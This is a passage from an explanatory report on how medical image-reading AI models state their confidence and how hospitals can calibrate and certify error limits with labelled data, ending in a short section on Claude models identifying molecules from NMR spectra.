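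−Σᵢ [zᵢ · log pᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ)]

This penalty is large when the curve gives a high probability to a wrong answer. Suppose the fit gives a = 5 and d = −4.25. For an answer stated at 0.95, a·c + d = 0.5, so the corrected confidence is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. For an answer stated at 0.85, it is σ(0) = 0.50.

On the same three mid-sized models, Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.24 to 0.04 on yes-or-no questions and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones. No prompt reduced it nearly as much. A variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group gives higher values, 0.11 and 0.10, but the test sets were so small that chance could account for much of that.

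AUROC did not change, because the correction curve keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. For InternVL3-8B on yes-or-no questions, it stayed at 0.52, barely better than chance.

### Adding a signal about the image

To change the order, a correction needs information that the stated confidence does not contain. Byun and colleagues added a score h for how likely the answer is to be a hallucination, meaning here an answer that the image does not support. They call the result hallucination-aware calibration:

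p = σ(a·c + b·h + d)

To get h, the model answers each question 10 times from the original image and 10 times from a slightly altered copy that keeps the medical content. A program groups answers with the same meaning, contrasts the two sets and measures how scattered the result is, with more scatter giving a higher h. In all 160 fits, b was zero or negative, so a higher h never raised the corrected confidence.

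Here are two invented answers, with the Platt values from above and a new fit of a = 5, b = −1 and d = −3.5:

| | Stated confidence | After Platt scaling | Hallucination score h | After adding h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.95 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| Answer B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

With an acceptance threshold of 0.6, Platt scaling lets through only A, and the new formula lets through only B.

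Averaged over all eight models, AUROC rose by 5.3 percentage points, and by 7.3 on open questions. Calibration error stayed about as low as with Platt scaling. The largest gains were for stated confidence on open questions, where InternVL3-8B rose from 0.61 to 0.74. Results were mixed on yes-or-no questions, where the gap between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" was a better signal.

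It is less clear that the improvement comes from the image, because computing h takes 20 extra answers, and agreement among repeated answers is informative by itself. On open questions, that agreement alone did as well as stated confidence combined with h for InternVL3-8B (AUROC 0.76 against 0.74) and LLaVA-NeXT-7B (0.71 against 0.70). Only Qwen3-VL-8B clearly did better with the combination (0.77) than with agreement alone (0.64).

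The score would also miss answers that don't depend on the image. A model that answers "yes" from the wording of the question alone would give the same answer to both versions of the image, so there would be no scatter and h would be low. This kind of correction should therefore catch answers that vary better than the firm, text-based ones that Lotfinia and colleagues found in chest X-ray models.

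### Retraining the model to state its confidence

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, addressed that blind spot by showing the model, during training, how its accuracy changes when the image is removed. They used two small open-weight models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 4,000 multiple-choice questions from the OmniMedVQA collection.

Each question appears in four versions:

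| | Original answer options | Altered answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Black image | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Altering the options means shuffling them and replacing the wrong ones with options from similar questions, so that a memorised pattern of options no longer helps. The model answers every version 10 times, and the share of right answers, r, becomes the target for its confidence, c. Training then minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

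- a Brier-style term, (c − r)², which pulls confidence towards the share of right answers;
- an anchor term, (c − 0.5)², which pulls it towards the middle of the scale and stops it from collapsing to the extremes;
- an image-text term, [(c₁ − c₃) − (r₁ − r₃)]², here for versions 1 and 3, which makes confidence change as much as accuracy does when the image or the options change;
- a stability term, which penalises the model for drifting away from the answers it gave before retraining.

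Suppose a model gets a question right 8 times in 10 with the image and 3 times in 10 with a black image, but states a confidence of 0.90 with the image and 0.85 with the black one. Accuracy fell by 0.50 and confidence by only 0.05, so the image-text penalty is (0.05 − 0.50)², or about 0.20. The penalty would be zero if confidence had also fallen by 0.50.

The retrained models did the following on new questions from OmniMedVQA and on two collections that they had not trained on:

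| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, OmniMedVQA | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| MedGemma-4B, PMC-VQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| MedGemma-4B, MedXpertQA | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OmniMedVQA | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, PMC-VQA | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MedXpertQA | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

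Average ECE fell by 63% for MedGemma-4B and by 70% for Qwen2-VL-7B. It rose only for MedGemma-4B on OmniMedVQA, probably because of the anchor term. The Brier-style term has weight λ and the anchor term has weight 1 − λ. Together, without the image-text term, they are smallest at c = λr + (1 − λ)/2, where c is the model's confidence in an answer and r is how often that answer is right. For MedGemma-4B, λ was 0.2, so the two terms pull confidence towards 0.60 even for an answer that is always right. The image-text term spreads the values out again, but not far enough. The retrained model answered 81% of the OmniMedVQA questions correctly with an average confidence of about 64%, so retraining had made it underconfident.

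Separation between right and wrong answers improved most on OmniMedVQA, which supplied the training questions. OmniMedVQA mixes many kinds of image, and the models may partly have learned which kinds they handle well, which would help less on the other collections. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the three, AUROC stayed at chance. The models had learned to be less confident on these questions in general, but their confidence still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

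Senoglu and colleagues also counted how many wrong recommendations a model would make per 100 cases if it gave one only when its confidence was at least 6 out of 10. On MedXpertQA, retraining cut MedGemma-4B's wrong recommendations from 76 to 25. But AUROC was at chance, so the remaining recommendations were probably still wrong about three-quarters of the time. On OmniMedVQA, the same threshold gave 71 right recommendations and 3 wrong ones, an error rate of about 4%.

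The four-version design helped MedGemma-4B more than Qwen2-VL-7B. When the researchers removed the image-text term, MedGemma-4B's AUROC on OmniMedVQA dropped from 0.93 to 0.74, while Qwen2-VL-7B's dropped only from 0.88 to 0.84. For Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier retraining method that uses only the ordinary version of each question averaged an AUROC of 0.68 across the three collections, compared with 0.69 for the four-version design. The stability term was essential for both models, whose accuracy on PMC-VQA fell by 15 or 16 points without it.

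This kind of retraining requires access to a model's weights, so a hospital cannot apply it to GPT, Claude or Gemini. Nobody has shown that it works as well on large models.

### Asking the same question twenty times

Repeating the question also works on commercial models. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4o on 94 five-option multiple-choice cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each model answered every case 20 times and stated its confidence each time.

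The simplest measure is the share of answers that back the most common option. It treats a three-to-two split among five answers the same as three answers for one option and one each for two others. An entropy score separates those cases. As Han and colleagues define it, with pᵢ for the share of answers that choose option i,

score = 1 − H / log₂ 5, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

The three-to-two split scores 0.58 and the more scattered one 0.41. In practice the two measures ranked answers about equally well.

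The researchers' own measure, the Top Weighted Score, combines agreement with stated confidence. For each option, it multiplies the share of answers that chose that option by their average stated confidence, then keeps the highest result. If 12 of 20 answers choose option A at an average confidence of 80%, A scores 48%. If the other 8 choose B at 90%, B scores 36%. The model's final answer is A, with a confidence of 48%.

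| Model | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, combined score | ECE, first stated confidence | ECE, agreement | ECE, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

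The clearest result is that Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, while agreement among its answers separated them fairly well. The difference is too large to be explained by chance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's first stated confidence worked at least as well as any method that needed 20 answers.

The evidence for the combined score is weaker. Han and colleagues devised it after seeing the results on these same 94 cases, and its lead over plain agreement is well within the margin of error. Some of its better calibration also comes simply from multiplying two numbers below 1, which gives a smaller number. Lowering an overconfident model's confidence reduces ECE whether or not the new score adds information.

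Taking the most common of 20 answers did not reliably make the models more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were very consistent, and its score fell slightly, from 70 right answers to 68. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's answers varied more, and its score rose from 46 to 52.

The method is also slow. GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to give one answer, and 20 answers to the same case took 29 minutes and about 128,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro took 18 minutes and 178,000 tokens for 20 answers. About 10 answers were enough for stable results, which halves the token use. Sending the requests at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce the tokens. This much time and computation may be acceptable for a hard case that a specialist would spend half an hour on, but it is not for every chest X-ray in a busy emergency department.

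All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may state their confidence better or worse.

### When the hospital or the image changes

A correction fitted to one set of images may not suit another. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (Basu, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers of the CLIP type, which compare an image with a short text for each possible label and turn the closeness of the match into a probability. One of these classifiers, PLIP, had an average confidence of 74% on each of two collections of tissue images, but it was right 58% of the time on one and 81% on the other. Lowering its confidence by 16 points would fix the first collection but leave its confidence on the second about 22 points too low.

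Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, tested this at scale, with 1,638 runs on eight CLIP-type models. They adapted the models to one collection of eye photographs, tissue images or chest X-rays, applied different calibration methods, and then measured ECE on that kind of data and on collections from elsewhere. The new collections differed in equipment, patients and how common each disease was. Averages over 12 combinations of model and image type, worked out from the published results, look like this:

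| Method | ECE, original source | ECE, new source |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.067 | 0.195 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.081 | 0.198 |
| The researchers' own training method | 0.059 | 0.186 |

Moving to a new source roughly tripled the error, a much larger effect than the choice of method. Temperature scaling, a close relative of Platt scaling, was no better than applying no correction. The researchers' own method, which trains the model to score the right label well above the others, had the lowest error in 10 of the 12 combinations on the original source but in only 4 on the new ones. It also increased the error on tissue images, because it corrects models that are not confident enough and the tissue models were already too confident.

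A method's performance on the original source is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work elsewhere. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven methods on the original source and on each new one, then compared the rankings in 30 tests. The average agreement was −0.06, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). None of the 30 tests showed statistically significant agreement, although with so few methods only a very close match could have reached significance.

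These classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels rather than answer questions, so the results may not fully apply to chatbots. The question-answering studies are more encouraging. Byun and colleagues fitted their hallucination-aware correction on one of three question sets and found that it worked about as well on the other two. Senoglu and colleagues' retrained models kept most of their calibration gains on new collections. But public question sets may resemble each other more than two hospitals do, and neither study used patients from a hospital where the model was in use.

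### Better numbers or a better order

Platt scaling and temperature scaling change the confidence scores but not how the answers rank by confidence. Prompts can also change the ranking, but unpredictably. Repeated answers, the hallucination score and retraining can all better separate right answers from wrong ones, because they add information from further answers or from training cases where the truth is known.

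The two kinds of repair work well together. A hospital could rank answers by how often the model repeats them, then fit Platt scaling on its own labelled cases so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time at that hospital. It would need to refit the curve after its scanners or patients change, and how many cases it can label limits how far it can trust the result.

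## Guaranteeing an error limit with a hospital's own labelled data

A hospital that has recalibrated a model's confidence still has to choose an acceptance threshold, and one that kept errors low on last month's cases may not do so next month. The brain MRI researchers picked their thresholds after seeing which answers were right, but a hospital has to set its threshold in advance and know how likely the error rate among accepted answers is to exceed the limit. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how many answers a hospital could accept under such a guarantee, and how many labelled questions the guarantee requires.

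### Testing each threshold

They used a procedure that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed for any model whose output depends on an adjustable setting. It treats every threshold as unsafe until labelled cases make that implausible:

1. The hospital sets an error budget, say 20%, and a failure chance, say 5%. The failure chance is the risk of ending up with a threshold whose true error rate is over budget.
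2. It lists candidate thresholds.
3. For each candidate, it counts the labelled answers that the threshold accepts and how many of them are wrong. It then works out how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly 20%.
4. It divides the 5% by the number of candidates, because each extra candidate is another chance for a bad threshold to look good by luck. This is the Bonferroni correction.
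5. It keeps the lowest threshold that passes, since that one accepts the most answers.

If a threshold accepts m labelled answers and k are wrong, the probability in step 3 for an error budget α is

P(k or fewer errors) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m. Requiring this probability to be small is the same as computing an upper confidence bound on the error rate and requiring the bound to be within budget.

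Here is an invented case with three candidates, so each must pass at 5% / 3, or 1.67%:

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Chance of so few errors if the true rate is 20% | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 100 | 11 | 11% | 1.3% | Yes |
| 0.80 | 150 | 22 | 15% | 6% | No |

The hospital would use 0.90. It would not use 0.80, where the observed error is 15%, because a threshold with a true error rate of 20% would show an error that low in about 6% of samples. If no candidate passes, the hospital has no guaranteed threshold and must review every answer.

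A less demanding correction is to test the thresholds in order, from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. The hospital must fix the order before looking at the labels, and start at a threshold that accepts enough answers for the test to have any chance of passing.

### Why 30 right answers out of 30 are not enough

Suppose a hospital tests a single threshold chosen in advance, and all 30 labelled answers that pass it are right. If the true error rate were 5%, this would still happen with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, so the result supports a 10% limit but not a 5% one.

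To certify 5%, the hospital needs 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means at least 59 accepted answers without an error. A single error raises the requirement to 93. Testing more thresholds raises it too:

| Error budget | One threshold | 100 thresholds, exact bound | 100 thresholds, bound used in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 | 39 |
| 10% | 29 | 73 | 82 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 | 168 |

Each figure is the smallest number of accepted answers that can pass when none of them is wrong. For single models, Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 100 thresholds with a slightly more cautious bound, which divides the allowed chance by a further 2.72. They also required every threshold to accept at least 30 labelled answers.

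A hospital needs to label more cases than the table suggests, because only accepted answers count. If a quarter of cases pass the threshold, getting 168 accepted answers means labelling about 670 cases.

### A limit on the average

A related method needs fewer labels but gives a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least strict setting for which

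(n / (n + 1)) · R + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average loss on n labelled cases and B is the largest possible loss on one case. With 1,000 cases, a maximum loss of 1 and a 10% limit, R can be at most 9.91%. The true loss then stays within 10% on average, taken over new cases and over all the labelled samples the hospital might have drawn. A hospital with an unlucky sample can be over the limit, and the method doesn't say how often this happens.

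It also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss on any case. Selective risk can increase under a stricter setting, as in the ten readings in the first section, where raising the threshold increased the error rate from 30% to 40%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore uses Learn-then-Test for accepting or withholding diagnoses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the requirement for procedures that are stable enough.

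Outlining organs on a CT scan does meet the requirement, because lowering the score at which a point counts as liver can only reduce the share of the liver that the software misses. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on this task, with a 10% limit on the average share missed. For the six easiest organs, the average guarantee needed 10 to 15 labelled scans to give a usable threshold, and the best high-probability method needed 25. But with 25 scans, outlines made under the average guarantee missed more than 10% of an organ in up to 17.4% of individual scans, and some missed almost the whole organ. With the high-probability method, at most 1.0% of scans exceeded the 10% limit.

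### What the models could certify

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used three public collections of medical image questions. SLAKE has 2,094 questions in English and Chinese about CT, MRI and X-ray images. GMAI-MMBench has 21,748 multiple-choice questions from more than 40 clinical tasks, and PATH-VQA has 6,111 questions about pathology images. Half of each collection served as the hospital's labelled data and the other half as test data.

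Five open-weight generalist models answered the questions: InternVL3.5-14B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-27B, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and DeepSeek-VL2. They averaged 61% accuracy on SLAKE, 47% on GMAI-MMBench and 40% on PATH-VQA. Each answer had nine confidence scores: two from token probabilities, three from asking the model again, and four from probes trained on everyday photographs. The researchers computed certified coverage, which is the share of test answers accepted by the threshold that passed, or zero if no threshold passed.

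With one threshold for all five models and a 20% error limit, the best score certified 11.5% of answers on SLAKE and 7.1% on GMAI-MMBench. No score certified any answers on PATH-VQA. The models' own 0-to-100 ratings, the closest to what a chatbot user sees, certified none on any of the three datasets.

A hospital would normally use one model, and the results for single models are much better. On SLAKE, the best score certified 47.8% of answers for InternVL3.5-14B, 54.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 50.7% for Gemma-3-27B. It certified 5% for DeepSeek-VL2 and none for LLaVA-NeXT-13B, which got more than half the questions wrong. These figures are slightly optimistic because each is the best of four scores. The 5% failure chance applies to each score separately, so a hospital that tried all four and kept the best could face a failure chance of up to 20%.

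Stricter error limits left far fewer answers certified. At a 10% limit, no shared threshold for all five models passed in the main tests, though some models taken individually had up to about a quarter of their SLAKE answers certified. At 5%, no answers were certified for any of 462 combinations of model, score, collection and label budget.

A shortage of labels partly explains the failure at the 5% limit. SLAKE had 1,047 labelled questions, and even a group of accepted answers with no errors would have had to include 168 of them, or 16%. On GMAI-MMBench, which had 10,878 labelled questions, 168 is under 2%. The method failed there because the scores could not be used to identify even a small group of answers that was right often enough.

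A better model that made 20 errors in 1,000 accepted answers would pass at a 5% error limit, even with 100 candidate thresholds. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the large commercial models.

The statistical correction was worth using despite its drawbacks. When the researchers instead took the lowest threshold with an observed error of 20% or less, the error on the test half exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. This is roughly as expected, because a threshold that just meets the limit on one sample is about as likely to exceed it as to meet it on the next. Certified thresholds exceeded the limit in 1 of 210 cases, with an error of 20.3%.

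### Why the best-calibrated score did not certify the most

As the first section noted, the score with the lowest ECE on SLAKE certified fewer answers than plain token probabilities did. This is because ECE covers all answers, while a certificate depends only on the highest-scoring ones. A score that is the same for every answer can have an ECE of zero, as with the ten readings, but it would certify nothing here because a threshold could only accept all the answers or none. Another score could have a high ECE and still rank a large, reliable group of answers first.

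AUROC has a similar weakness, because it includes answers with scores far below any threshold a hospital would use. On GMAI-MMBench, a probe called BICR had an AUROC of 0.627 and certified 2.1% of answers. A score based on how spread out the token probabilities are had an AUROC of 0.625 and certified 7.1%.

### Five answers to one question

The test for all five models together is easy to get wrong because each question has five answers, and several models are likely to miss the same hard question. The five answers therefore contain less information than answers to five separate questions.

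In the extreme case, all five models are always right or wrong together. If they answer 12 questions without an error, the hospital has 60 right answers but only 12 independent results, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 22%. Treating all 60 answers as independent would wrongly certify a limit of 5%.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the size of this mistake. BICR certified 26.9% of SLAKE answers when every answer was treated as independent, and 6.0% when the question was treated as the unit. The larger figure was not valid, because its threshold gave an average error of 20.9% per question on the test half, above the 20% limit. The threshold for the smaller figure gave 9.1%.

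To count by question, they took the share of each question's accepted answers that were wrong and averaged these shares over questions. The exact binomial formula does not cover fractions, so they used a bound based on betting. In its simplest form, an imaginary gambler bets before each question that the share of wrong answers will be below the error limit. If the true average were at or above the limit, the gambler could not expect to profit, so a large enough gain is evidence that the average is below it. For the guarantee to have at most a 5% chance of failing, the gambler's money must grow twentyfold.

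Even the question may be too small a unit to count by. SLAKE's 2,094 questions cover only 180 images, or about 12 questions per image. The researchers divided the questions at random, and every image in the test half also appeared in the labelled half. The guarantee therefore covers new questions about images already in the labelled half, whereas a hospital mostly has new images. When the researchers counted by image, they could not certify anything on SLAKE for the five models together with any of the nine original scores. A hospital that takes several scans of each patient should probably count by patient.

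### Using half the labels to retrain a probe

A hospital can use all its labels to test thresholds, or use some of them to improve the confidence score first. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried the second option. They trained new probes on half the labelled questions and tested thresholds on the other half, without changing the models or their answers.

With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, this raised BICR's certified coverage for the five models together from 6.8% to 37.6%. Counted by image, it rose from 0% to 30.6%. Even that may be optimistic for new patients, because the retraining questions concerned the same images. With 2,500 labels, certified coverage reached 9.3% on GMAI-MMBench and 11.4% on PATH-VQA.

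Some of the gain on SLAKE comes from putting five models on the same scale. Using the same half of the labels for Platt scaling of each model raised certified coverage to 15.0%. This would not happen with a single model, because Platt scaling keeps its answers in the same order. The results for single models are therefore a better guide for a hospital. The table shows certified coverage on SLAKE with BICR at a 20% budget, averaged over five samples of labels. The first figure in each cell is for testing thresholds only, and the second is for retraining on half the labels.

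| Model | Accuracy | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72% | 4% / 11% | 6% / 43% | 31% / 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 30% / 0% | 49% / 5% | 54% / 65% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% | 6% / 0% | 15% / 19% | 38% / 52% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 52% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% | 4% / 12% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 48% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

With 500 labels, retraining leaves only 250 for testing thresholds. This removed most of the benefit for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose original score was already good. For InternVL3.5-14B, the better score more than made up for having fewer labels for testing. Many of the smaller averages include samples that yielded no certified threshold, so a hospital could pay for 250 or 500 labels and still have no usable threshold.

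### How much comes from the wording of the question

A retrained probe might learn only which kinds of question a model tends to get right. Naming the type of scan is easier than identifying a disease, for example, and a probe could learn this without any information about the image. The researchers tested for this with a simple classifier given only the question's words, its category in the collection, and the same labels as the retrained probe. Each cell shows AUROC and certified coverage for the five models together, with 1,000 labels for SLAKE and 2,500 for the others.

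| Source of confidence | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR trained on everyday photographs | 0.70, 6.8% | 0.63, 0.4% | 0.59, 0% |
| Question only | 0.79, 13.3% | 0.69, 0% | 0.78, 0% |
| Question plus original BICR score | 0.81, 29.2% | 0.71, 0% | 0.80, 1.0% |
| Retrained BICR | 0.84, 37.6% | 0.72, 9.3% | 0.83, 11.4% |

The question-only classifier separated right from wrong answers better than the original probe did on all three collections, so most of the improvement in AUROC from retraining could have come from the questions. But the questions alone cannot explain the certified coverage, especially on GMAI-MMBench and PATH-VQA, where the question-only classifier had no certified coverage.

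The result is less favourable for InternalInspector, the other retrained probe. On SLAKE, it certified 18.4% after retraining, while its original score combined with the question text certified 24.1%. Anyone who reports a better confidence score for medical images should compare it with a question-only classifier.

### Replacing the image

Two further tests examined whether the models used the images and whether their confidence reflected this. The first test replaced each image with a black picture. The models then missed 61% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, and their accuracy on GMAI-MMBench fell to 26%, close to the 24% expected from guessing. Unlike some of the chest X-ray models in the earlier tests, these five depended on the image for most of their correct answers.

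The second test used 5,000 GMAI-MMBench questions and replaced each image with three unrelated everyday photographs in turn. If an answer's wording never changed, the model had probably not used the image. These answers were 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the rest, so a good confidence score should have been about that much lower for them.

Only P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is correct, fell by a statistically significant amount, 1.4 points. None of the four probes did, and two were about 2 points more confident in the answers that ignored the image. BICR showed no significant drop before or after retraining, even though its training contrasts real images with blank ones.

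This evidence is limited because the expected drop was small and the replacement pictures were not medical. The main result also excludes Gemma-3-27B, which gave only five unchanging answers, and including that model makes the P(True) result disappear. Still, a certificate can hold even when the confidence behind it does not reflect that the model ignored the scan.

### What the guarantee leaves out

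The guarantee limits the average error rate, but not the error rate for any one answer or group of patients. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, illustrate this with a related method that lists possible diagnoses and is guaranteed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. If 95% of patients are white, the guarantee can be met with lists that are right for 92% of white patients and only 62% of Black patients. In their own test on skin images, the overall guarantee held, but the lists missed melanoma more often than the guaranteed rate. A hospital can certify each group separately, but it then needs labelled cases from every group.

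The average also counts all errors equally, however serious. Khanmohammadi and colleagues sorted question types into three levels of potential harm, with help from a language model but no clinician. On SLAKE, the models got 79% of the least serious questions right and 43% of the most serious. Answers to the most serious questions made up 15% of all answers but only 5% of those BICR would accept at a 20% error rate, so most of the review work saved would be on less serious questions. On GMAI-MMBench, the models did better on the serious questions.

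A guarantee also applies only to new cases drawn from the same source as the labelled ones. Adhikary and colleagues set thresholds for outlining 12 organs on one collection of CT scans, then applied them to patients from another. For seven organs, the average share of the organ missed exceeded the 10% limit. For the duodenum, that share rose from 6% to 30%. Two of the five organs that stayed within the limit did so only because their thresholds marked every point in the scan as the organ.

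*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) lists differences between brain-imaging sites that can break such guarantees, including magnet strength, manufacturers' scanning sequences and the patients themselves. A change in the mix of cases alone can be enough, as the brain MRI results showed when the share of slices with a tumour changed. *A Gentle Introduction* gives the example of a clinic where only 5% of patients are infants, but the labelled set is half infants and half adults.

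If the hospital knows the new mix, it can give the labelled adults more weight. This works only if the same scan still implies the same diagnosis, which a hospital often cannot assume. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that guarantees for changing data generally hold only in the long run or with some slack in the limit. Collecting new labels is safer, and Mehrtens and colleagues restored their guarantee with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics.

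Finally, the guarantee depends on accurate labels. GPT-5 mini graded the answers in the main study, and one of the researchers, who was not a clinician, checked 200 free-form ones. The researcher accepted 6 of the 100 answers that GPT-5 mini had marked wrong and rejected 1 of the 100 it had marked right. Strict grading like this makes certified coverage slightly too low, which is safer than making it too high. Gemini 3 Flash, tested as an alternative grader, wrongly accepted 15 of the 200. Grading that lenient could lead a hospital to certify a threshold whose real error rate exceeds the limit.

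### Choosing by the number of labels

For a 20% error budget, the results suggest different choices depending on how many cases a hospital can label:

- **None.** No threshold is safe to use. Accepting every answer with a probe confidence of at least 0.8 exceeded 20% error in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, probe and collection where it accepted anything, and the error reached 72% in one of them.
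- **Up to about 250.** Testing thresholds is the better use of the labels, and it is likely to work only for a single model that is already fairly accurate and has a good confidence score.
- **About 500.** Either option can win, depending on the model. If the hospital retrains a probe, using a quarter of the labels for that and the rest for thresholds may work better than an even split. For the five models together on SLAKE, this certified 14.5% of answers on average, compared with 9.8%.
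- **1,000 to 2,500.** Retraining a probe on half the labels usually certifies more, with 1,000 enough on SLAKE and 2,500 needed on the other two collections.

A hospital can try both options on the same labels, but it should then allow each only half the allowed chance of failure. A hospital that uses GPT, Claude or Gemini cannot retrain a probe, so it can only test thresholds on stated confidence or on agreement among repeated answers.

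Testing fewer thresholds reduces the number of labels a hospital needs. To certify an error rate of at most 5%, an exact bound needs 149 accepted answers with no errors if the hospital tests 100 thresholds, but 90 if it tests five. The hospital must choose the five before it looks at the labels, which it can do by running the model on unlabelled cases and seeing how many answers each threshold would accept.

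## Identifying molecules from NMR and mass spectra

A question about a scan often has only a few possible answers, but a chemist identifying a molecule from its spectrum may have to choose among thousands of candidates made of the same atoms. In 2026, researchers tested two Claude models on this task, using data from different instruments. Claude Opus 4.7 did very well on nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra of newly made compounds. The later Claude Opus 5, reading tandem mass spectra without other software, identified about half of a set of well-known compounds but only one of 50 obscure ones. Part of the difference between the two models' results comes from what the instruments record.

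### What the two instruments record

An NMR instrument places a sample in a strong magnetic field and measures the radio frequencies that the sample's atomic nuclei absorb. The electrons around a nucleus shift that frequency slightly, so each chemically distinct hydrogen or carbon atom produces a peak whose position depends on the atoms nearby. This position is called the chemical shift and is measured in parts per million (ppm). In a hydrogen spectrum, the size of a peak shows how many hydrogens produced it, and its splitting into smaller peaks shows how many hydrogens sit on neighbouring atoms.

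A chemist can often piece these clues together one at a time. *MolQuest* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of a compound with the formula C₁₀H₂₂O₃S. The compound has ten carbons but only three carbon peaks, which suggests two identical halves. One unsplit hydrogen peak at 0.95 ppm accounts for 18 hydrogens, which fits three CH₃ groups around a central carbon in each half. The other four hydrogens appear near 3.6 ppm and probably belong to a CH₂ group attached to oxygen in each half. That leaves a sulfur and one more oxygen to join the halves, and the compound is dineopentyl sulfite.

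A tandem mass spectrometer gives molecules an electric charge, selects those of one mass, breaks them apart and records the mass and abundance of the charged fragments. (Strictly, it measures mass divided by charge.) A fragment's mass limits which atoms it can contain but doesn't show how they were connected. A molecule can also break in several competing ways, and its atoms can rearrange as it breaks. Asher, Stienstra and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, say this is why success with NMR may not carry over to mass spectra. In NMR, an atom's chemical shift is roughly the sum of contributions from its local surroundings, so a reader can infer parts of the molecule from the peaks. Fragmentation depends on more of the molecule at once and varies with the instrument.

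Mass spectrometry needs far less material than NMR and works on complex mixtures, so laboratories use it to look for unknown compounds in blood or river water. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can name only about 10% of the signals they detect this way. Chemists more often use NMR on a compound they have made and purified, when they already expect a particular structure. Mass spectrometry therefore tends to be used when less is known about the compound, even though structures are harder to infer from mass spectra than from NMR spectra.

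### Claude on NMR spectra

In *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (2026), David Kamber, a chemist at Claude's developer, Anthropic, first tested the easier task of predicting the spectrum of a known structure. Chemists do this to check whether a measured spectrum fits the compound they meant to make. Kamber compared three Claude models with two standard programs, ChemDraw and MestReNova, on 20 compounds from recent preprints.

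Claude Opus 4.7 had an average error of 0.079 ppm for hydrogen, the lowest of any tool. Its average error for carbon was 1.37 ppm, close to MestReNova's 1.48. Kamber counts a carbon prediction as correct if it is within 1 ppm, so even the lowest average error is outside that range, although a few large errors could have raised it. The Claude models also predicted the spacing between split peaks to within about 0.5 hertz on average, compared with about 2 hertz for the two programs, but the test had only 33 such spacings.

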